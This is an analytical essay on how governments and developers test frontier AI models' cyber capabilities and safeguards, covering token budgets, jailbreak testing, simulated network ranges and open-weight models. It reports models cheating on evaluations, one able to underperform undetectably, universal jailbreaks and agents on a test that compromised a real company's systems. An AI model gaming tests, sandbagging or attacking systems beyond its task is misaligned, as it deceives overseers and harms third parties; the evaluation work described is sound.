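*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also attributes missed failures to this difference in scale, and proposes extrapolating from a small test to the volume of real use. Angell and colleagues instead build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, count its harmful answers, and correct for how much more likely each answer was in that version than in the original. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Their method needs access to the model's inner workings, so a government tester who can only send requests through the developer's servers couldn't use it without the developer's help.

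### Elicitation and the lower bound

Even a thousand test runs will mislead if testers do too little to draw out the model's abilities and give it too few tools. A model that fails a task when it can only write text may complete it when it can also run programs and correct its mistakes. Each result therefore describes the model in one set-up, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a claim about a model's ability as incomplete unless it includes the test set-up.

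The computing power a model is given during a test can greatly affect how capable it appears. Testers usually limit it by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. Until late 2025 the cap seldom mattered, because models got confused or stuck long before they reached it. Newer models can work productively for much longer. *More compute, more capability*, published by UK AISI in July 2026, estimated the length of cyber task, measured by the time a human would need, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. Testers using only the smaller cap would have greatly underestimated the models and could not have told this from their results.

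A low token cap affects results most on the longest tasks. According to the institute, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. In the study with Irregular, the models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after testers raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a danger threshold.

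For these reasons, a capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A test can show that a model is able to carry out an attack, but not that it is unable to, because a model that failed might succeed with different tools, a larger budget or different instructions. UK AISI acknowledges in its trends report that it may generally underestimate how capable models are.

The gap between the score and the true ceiling has a limit. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, finds that extra computing power brings diminishing returns and that performance eventually levels off. On a set of health questions, UK AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget. More computing power seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If the score stops rising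 as testers add tokens, they have better reason to think it is near the ceiling, at least with the tools they chose. If it is still rising when the money runs out, they should say so in their report.

A common view is that testers should try as hard to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities as the attackers they are worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether their elicitation matches what likely attackers would do. A hostile state can afford engineers and a great deal of computing power, while a lone criminal probably can't, so the same model may need two assessments. This gap in resources matters less over time because tokens get cheaper.

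A test can also overstate what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got full marks on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, says the result may be inflated because Astra had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. The perfect score was therefore poor evidence of Astra's ability, but Astra also did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a second test that OpenAI built from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. A perfect score also doesn't show how much more the model could have done.

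Poor test design can also inflate a score. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the name of a setting in the test software let early versions of the model work out how many correct answers to look for. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model achieved it without such shortcuts, so testers have to read the successful runs as well as the failures.

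Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without being detected.

### From a score to added harm

Even a genuine high score doesn't show how much the model adds to what people can already do. Alex Stamos raised this issue when he objected to the restrictions on Fable 5 on the grounds that other public models presented the same risks. Testers need a comparison to measure this. They can run older models on the same tasks, or they can compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet, as researchers did in a laboratory trial with novices.

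How much risk Kimi K3 adds depends on which models it is compared with. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model and until then the most cyber-capable one whose weights anyone could download. The best American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. But CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For someone with bad intentions, the relevant comparison is with what the American models will do for the public, so Kimi K3 could add more than the scores suggest.

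Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a cumulative rise in risk. If six models in a row each raise attackers' success rate by a tenth, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise it by 77%. A fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine in 2022, would reveal that rise. But it would eventually lead reviewers to fail every new model, including those that add no risk beyond that of models already available. Reviewers probably need both baselines, and they need to say which one they used.

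A model's ability to help with an attack doesn't necessarily lead to harm, because an attack also takes money, patience, a target and sometimes physical materials, and a model can't supply all of these. Tests can also be easier or harder than real attacks. The simulated networks that governments use are easier in one respect, because they have no defenders trying to throw the intruder out. OpenAI's test of whether Astra could break into well-protected software was harder in another, because the experts supervising it for safety weren't allowed to give the model any ideas. That is a sensible way to measure what the model can do alone, but OpenAI notes that in most research of this kind a person steers the model away from dead ends. A skilled criminal would do the same, and together they might achieve more than the model did in the test.

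When researchers can't safely test a dangerous task, they test a similar one, and someone has to decide what score would be worrying. In one of its biology tests, OpenAI asked Astra to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. The company set the warning line at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting such a line is difficult. Astra scored 0.40, which is some reassurance that the model's skill is limited, but nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 0.60.

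### What safeguard tests can establish

A developer whose model has a dangerous ability can still argue that users won't be able to reach it. In safeguard tests, testers check that claim by trying to jailbreak the model, which means getting past its refusals and filters. A universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests without much adjustment.

Like a capability test, a test of a model's safeguards can show that a weakness exists but can't rule one out. If testers fail to break through, they have learned only that they found no way in during the time they had. UK AISI says in its trends report that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. When it examined GPT-5.5, OpenAI's spring 2026 model, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest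 models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model is a better measure of its safeguards than a pass or fail. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain malicious requests, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. An increase that large could stop many casual offenders, even if a determined team still succeeded.

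Developers more often publish refusal rates, which are easy to misunderstand. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is clearly more resistant to these requests, since the share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

The 91.5% figure is an average over many requests, so it doesn't measure the share of attackers who would fail. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, a user would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 99% chance in 50. At the other extreme, the model might refuse most of the requests every time and answer the same few every time. Repeating a refused request would then gain a user nothing, and the 8.5% would be a fixed set of gaps that OpenAI could close. The truth is probably somewhere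 in between, but the average doesn't show where.

How OpenAI builds such tests also affects what they can show. Its system card describes a fixed set of adversarial requests that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models do badly on them, which exaggerates the contrast with Astra. An attacker who studied Astra itself might also do better than the old requests did. OpenAI partly guards against this by taking half of the requests from an attacker whose work it had kept out of Astra's training. It also runs a more demanding test, which is the right design for judging how well the model resists a persistent user. The attacker adapts over a conversation, and the model passes only if it resists every one of a given number of attempts.

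However, OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on the model alone. The public product adds filters, monitors and account bans, so every failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the misuse. Many harmful projects would also need more than one forbidden answer. If a project needed 20 and each attempt were independent, it would take an average of about 49 attempts at Sol's rate and about 235 at Astra's, so a refusal rate below 100% can still be valuable if someone is watching the account.

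Four private companies hired to break Astra's safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required both a real gain in forbidden help and a model that still worked well afterwards. That result doesn't rule out jailbreaks that fell short of the criteria, and OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks. The company says it has mitigated them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, found that Astra's guarded version refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also answered fewer of the harmless ones, 95.3% against Sol's 99%, so part of the improvement came from making the model less helpful to legitimate users.

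### What changes after release

A review before release describes a model as it is at the time of testing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. Popular models are almost certain to change in this way, because much of the software industry's work is now finding new uses for them.

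Some of the best evidence that a test can underestimate a model comes from scaffolds, the software that engineers build around a model so it can use tools and break a job into steps. UK AISI used a public set of programming tasks to compare models in a basic scaffold with models in the best scaffold from outside developers. The difference was largest in late 2024, when better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The newest models with a basic scaffold generally did worse than the previous generation with a good one. A reviewer who tested a model with only a basic scaffold would have underestimated what people could do with it a few months later, even though the model hadn't changed. UK AISI's more recent data suggest that the difference is shrinking, but the institute isn't sure why.

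Further training after release can also raise a model's ability, whether the developer continues training it or a customer adapts it to a specialised task. Even if the model doesn't change, an attack that takes 50 million tokens becomes practical for more people as tokens get cheaper.

A product can change within weeks of its release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, for example, and by 29 September it had added an appendix to the system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A government that tested Astra in August would have learned about dots only if OpenAI had also handed over the agent software or testers had built something similar.

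Access can also change after release. Under OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a program proving that a flaw is exploitable. Under Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI plans to widen this access over time. Later decisions about who gets which setting may therefore matter as much as the original release.

Safeguards can improve after release, because the developer can block a newly discovered jailbreak within days. They can also weaken as attackers share what they learn. Repeated testing can detect these changes, which a single review in the weeks before launch can't. The American agreements of 2024 provided for access to models both before and after release.

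### Acting on a result in time

A test result that is correct and remains correct is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. Besides the developer, these include software makers, who can fix flaws, and hospital and power station operators, who can protect their networks.

OpenAI acted before it released Astra. In August 2026 it announced extra monitoring of the model and said it would work with government agencies to test the model's capabilities. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the most serious in its own rules, and it kept the most advanced cyber functions from most users at launch. Early testing is supposed to work this way, but it depended here on the company's willingness to act on its own findings.

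Defenders had much less time to prepare for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment on 23 July, which gave defenders up to four days' warning before the weights were due. The agencies had no agreement that let them ask Moonshot to wait, so they could only warn people about the release.

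Secrecy can also leave defenders less time to prepare. If a test result is classified, officials may know that a certain kind of attack is about to become easier, while the bank or water company that needs to defend against it doesn't.

### Models that no Western reviewer sees in advance

The companies that have agreed to early testing are mostly American. Chinese developers generally release their models without showing them to Western governments first, and several leading ones publish the weights. A review in Washington or London can't block the release of these models or keep safeguards on them.

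UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and compared its scores with those of closed models. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The seven-month figure comes from GLM-5.2's performance in longer simulated attacks, which the institute regards as weaker evidence. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months.

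The short tasks had a cap of 2.5 million tokens, low enough to hide much of what recent models can do. To check this, the institute ran a larger set of tasks with 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. The institute says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across several fields, not just cyber. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which thought the gap might be widening. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could now solve a kind of long attack exercise that closed models had first solved in early 2026, but the best closed models remained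 much more reliable. UK AISI cautions that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lag could therefore grow for a while, though all of these estimates are under a year.

When an open-weight model does catch up, repeated attempts become cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 500 attempts would cost $42,500 with Opus and about $600 with DeepSeek. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's price advantage because its model is less capable, but an attacker running it privately could fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing.

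A review before release can give defenders time to prepare, even if a similar model will be free to download within months. By testing a closed American model, officials learn roughly what an open one will be able to do later in the year. UK AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. If testers also see the closed model 30 days before its release, the preparation time increases from 4–7 months to about 5–8.

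The lag would exist even if no government tested models, but people learn from the review what to prepare for, and some can start early. This helps a software company that can repair a flaw in a week much more than a hospital with equipment it can't update or replace within the year. The estimate covers only cyber ability, and UK AISI warns against applying it to other fields.

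## Can tests detect a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks?

Tests can detect this ability, probably better than they can detect the other abilities that worry officials. Testers can ask a model to break into a network and see whether it succeeds. By December 2026, UK AISI had found that two OpenAI models could take over a well-protected practice network in every run that finished. It is harder to tell from such a result how the model would do against a company whose security staff are watching, or whether releasing it would help attackers more than the people repairing the flaws.

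### Why hacking is convenient to test

Hacking happens on computers, so a test can closely resemble real hacking. A security tester can build a network from the same operating systems and programs that companies use, disconnect it from the internet, and let the model attack it. Testing whether a model could help grow a dangerous virus requires a substitute task, because the real experiment is too dangerous.

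Success is also easy to check. Testers hide a piece of data that only a successful intruder should be able to read, and a program compares it with what the model submits, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds expert. A model can still pass by cheating, as UK AISI reported in July 2026.

Testers can also reset the network and repeat the test, or run a dozen copies at once. The exercise costs little more than the computing power, and a failed run harms nobody.

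### Single challenges

The simplest cyber test is a self-contained puzzle that needs one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Security professionals call these puzzles capture-the-flag challenges, after the hidden data, or "flag", that proves success. They test whether a model has the individual skills an attack requires.

UK AISI has a suite of 96 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, and it uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. It describes each level by the kind of person who could typically solve the tasks. Of the 70, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and only eight need an expert with more than ten.

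Models have improved quickly at these levels. The success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that top scores on Cybench, a public set of challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

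Scores like these make it hard to measure whether the next model is better. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in one of the institute's suites, even under a tight token cap. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, so the suite couldn't show how long tasks would have to be before the models started to fail. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* also relays the institute's warning that the time a task takes people is an inexact guide to its difficulty for models, which struggle with some quick tasks and find some long ones easy.

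A second weakness is that the puzzles, however hard, don't test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Breaking into an organisation can take dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step may still lose track of the plan or fail to recover when something doesn't work. The institute built cyber ranges for this reason.

### Simulated networks

The institute's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest alone. The designers planted a sequence of weaknesses that leads to the goal.

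In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Opus 4.6, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Step counts are useful because they show progress in models that never finish, but they don't show why a model stops. It may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but be bad at long projects.

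Three successes in 10 attempts prove that the model can complete the attack, but provide little evidence of how reliably it can do so. As with Kimi K3's one success in 10, the result is compatible with a wide range of true success rates. For three successes, the exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65%. If an attacker gets only one try before being detected, a model at the bottom of that range would usually fail, while one at the top would usually succeed.

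A newer version of Mythos completed the range in 6 of 10 runs in May, twice the earlier version's success rate. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap this large would occur about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, which is better evidence of improvement. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs in the first account of its test, by Digital Watch, and in 3 of 10 in the institute's May figures, but the samples are too small for that difference to mean much.

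The institute stopped each run at 100 million tokens while performance was still improving, as Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* notes.

The table gives the published results for models that completed a range at least once, using the May figure for GPT-5.5.

| Range | Model | Completed runs solved | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
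| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (December) | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

### Zero Energy

The last two rows come from Zero Energy, a much harder range whose results the AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The designers worked out in advance how an attacker might threaten the network, and experts reviewed its security, so any way in was one the designers had missed.

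Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of the set-up. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its architecture. The network has separate areas for office work, administration and research, and its machines run software that looks for malicious activity. Each model began on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any of the company's accounts. It had to gain administrative control of the research area without any hints.

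GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines mostly cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

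Some news stories compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack the same network.

The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models solved it the first time the institute used it. The people who build these tests are among the best-informed forecasters of what models can do, so their mistake is a reason to distrust anyone's confident predictions about next year's models. Two models now solve the range every time, so the institute can use it to rank them only by speed and cost.

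How the models got in may matter more than their score. The institute says they formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. One reason may be that models could get through the earlier ranges just by finding the weaknesses the designers had left.

The test was also flawed because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. In effect, the models started with a foothold in the network, so the result is little evidence of whether they could have got through the outer defences. Companies do make mistakes like this, and attackers look for them. But the institute had meant to test the whole break-in, and in the next version it plans to test separately from the two starting points, outside the network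 and already inside it.

### Searches for unknown flaws in real software

In the third kind of test, the model attacks real products. Nobody has planted a weakness in them, so the model may have to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. This test comes closest to measuring the ability that worries officials, because an attacker with a zero-day in a popular program can use it against everyone who runs that program.

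Irregular, the security company that also works with UK AISI, has a test of this kind called FrontierCyber. Its 226 challenges use current software and hardware. Some require the model to find a new flaw, while in others it can exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

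| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The increase is large, but the difficulty labels look unreliable. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Irregular's staff evidently do not always predict correctly which challenges will be hard for a model, so the score of zero at the top level is less reassuring than it seems.

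The specific flaws Astra found are more persuasive than the percentages. It found flaws in a widely used database system, part of a common web browser, and an up-to-date mobile device. The browser result was only part of an attack, because the testers switched off the sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised browser from reaching the rest of the computer. Irregular withheld the technical details and is reporting the flaws to the makers.

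If a model finds a previously unknown flaw in a product, that is very strong evidence of its ability, since it can't have memorised the flaw. Failure is harder to interpret, because the product may have no flaw that even the best hacker could find. In a range with planted weaknesses, the testers know that a way in exists.

Irregular, a commercial evaluator that works closely with OpenAI and other developers, assessed Astra together with OpenAI. It has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests, and also an incentive to make its tests look important, which would push its findings in the opposite direction. Neither is grounds for dismissing the scores, but outsiders can't easily check them while the details of the flaws are secret.

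### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

OpenAI's own rules turn evidence of this sort into a rating. As OpenAI defines the "Critical" level, which it gave Astra in September 2026, a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
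- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

For the first condition, OpenAI cites tests that its experts led. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. The results are impressive, but the condition requires success in "many" critical systems, and the public evidence covers only a few targets.

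Irregular's assessment does not fit the rating well. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The disagreement may be mostly about wording, because neither company has published what distinguishes a hardened target from a fully hardened one. Two competent evaluators could therefore rate the same model differently.

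UK AISI's December results support OpenAI's judgement, particularly on the second condition, as Thesis9 explains. Zero Energy was a hardened target, and the models were given only a goal. By then, OpenAI had also given GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating. Outside confirmation of a company's rating is useful because the company writes the rules, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. In this case, the outside evidence came three months after OpenAI had acted.

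### From a practice network to a real one

None of these ranges has an active defender, which is their most important omission. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. In a real company, a security team might notice strange traffic and disconnect a machine, and it would have 15 hours to do so during a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run.

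Irregular's set of short challenges includes some that test evasion, the ability to avoid detection. Astra's average success rate on these was 52% and Sol's was 51%, although Astra was far ahead on the larger test suites. The whole set has only 22 challenges, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that stealth may not improve along with the ability to find flaws, which is all that ranges without defenders measure.

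Other features made Zero Energy easier. The institute disabled OpenAI's cyber safeguards and turned off one Windows security feature that didn't work in the simulation, and the machines lacked the newest security updates. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute's view that a real attacker would have to deal with safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace any security team. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it found a way around them. OpenAI then updated them, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

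Some test conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are in practice. The models had no internet access or human partner, and they might have done better with better supporting software or a larger budget. The institute did not measure how much they could help a skilled criminal. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post.

Real networks can be harder or easier to attack than the range. Zero Energy was small, with no cloud services, no employees who might click on malicious links and no forgotten old machines. A larger network is harder for an intruder to navigate but has more ways in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

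Nobody has measured how large any of these effects is, so they can't simply be added up. Haigh's response for the National Cyber Security Centre, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. He doesn't regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. His estimate seems reasonable, but it is an expert's opinion based on the security practices his agency commonly sees, and no test has yet checked it.

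A better test would put trained defenders in the range and measure how often and how quickly they catch the model. The institute has announced two changes for the next Zero Energy, stronger isolation of the network and two separate starting points, but neither would add trained defenders.

An accident in 2026 showed that AI models' ability to attack simulated systems extends to at least some live ones. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cyber test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

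### Attacks in 2026

Criminals' use of AI rose sharply in autumn 2026. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In November or shortly before, an AI-assisted attack disabled some online services for days at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. Others hit the Canadian government and the European Commission.

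Part of the November increase may come from victims and investigators looking harder for signs of AI because the subject was in the news. But the NCSC has also described specific incidents, which are hard to attribute to a change in reporting.

The attacks were strikingly ordinary. Since September the attackers had used autonomous tools, originally made for companies to test their own security, against systems exposed to the internet. They exploited weak passwords and careless configuration. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC says that they used no new software flaws, nor even known flaws that the victims had failed to fix. The attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, because a tool can find within minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

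These attacks therefore required little of the skill that Zero Energy and FrontierCyber measure. Even perfect government testing of every American frontier model could have failed to prevent them, because many of the attackers probably didn't use one. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that they combined the tools with cheap open-weight models or bought access from illegal resellers. Those resellers may have been selling access to closed models, so some of the attackers may have used frontier models after all. OpenAI released Astra in the same month that the attacks picked up, but the timing alone is not enough reason to blame Astra for the rise.

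In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in a speech that vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" can now be found and exploited at a new scale, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*.

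Tests of advanced hacking are more useful for forecasting next year's attacks than for explaining this year's. They would be irrelevant if attackers' tools stayed as they are, but Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. By then, a company that has fixed its weak passwords may face attackers who can break in without them.

### The same skill in a defender's hands

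A model that can find software flaws can help both criminals and the companies that wrote the software, so a high score on a cyber test doesn't settle whether releasing the model would do more harm than good.

The British government has used frontier models in its own cyber defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study from June 2026, describes a pilot by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the technology department. In a series of hackathons, teams used models to look for weaknesses in the government's public code, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June 2026 that models were finding vulnerabilities that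 would once have taken "weeks or months" to find.

Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026) concludes from the pilot that the choice of model matters less than how people set it up. If that is true for defenders, it is probably true for attackers too. The pilot didn't include simulated attacks on networks, so it provides evidence about finding flaws in code but not about catching intruders.

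In a similar exercise, UK AISI engineers spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the exercise as a valuable lesson in how models perform on live systems. Both accounts come from officials who wanted the projects to work. Even so, a model that can find unplanned weaknesses in Zero Energy would probably be of some use to the people who run a network like it.

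Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code, they can search it openly for as long as they like, and when they fix a flaw in a popular program, they remove it for everyone who installs the update. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed or haven't yet fixed.

A contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, gives a rough idea of how many software flaws can remain after AI systems try to find and repair them. In the final, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' AI systems searched software in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that they found 54 and repaired 43, which left 27 unrepaired. That result was excellent for the time, and newer models would surely do better.

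Defenders have to detect attacks as well as find flaws. Simbian, a company that sells security software, tested 11 frontier models on their ability to spot attacks. To pass, a model had to detect more than half of the evidence for every type of attacker behaviour in the test. None did, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. Simbian chose this threshold, and a model could fail by missing it on just one type. But if models are better at breaking in than at detecting break-ins, releasing them may help attackers before it helps defenders.

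Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how fast people can repair the flaws that models find. Models that are better at finding flaws may leave browsers safer after a few bad months, but they won't do the same for equipment that nobody can update. No test of a model can measure which side will gain more, because that depends on the state of other people's computers.

### What defenders can do with a warning

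If a test score isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, it is mainly useful as a warning. The most direct way to act on that warning is to let defenders use the model first. This is the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the trusted partners in Executive Order 14409 and OpenAI's limits on Astra's advanced cyber functions.

Defenders with early access to a model can use it to find which lines of their own code to change. They can't learn that from a published score or a public warning. After the Mythos test in April 2026, British ministers wrote to businesses that the model was "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than earlier ones. According to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, they advised businesses to take the subject seriously at board level, fix basic weaknesses and sign up for official alerts. Haigh's advice in December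 was more urgent, and included repairing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, but he acknowledged that none of it was new.

The December result also shows that a public warning may not be timed to a model's release. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, and the institute published its findings two weeks later. The delay was probably not very dangerous, because OpenAI had its own assessment and released the model with tighter safeguards. Most defenders, however, got the warning after the model was out, and its value to them was in the months left before open-weight models catch up.

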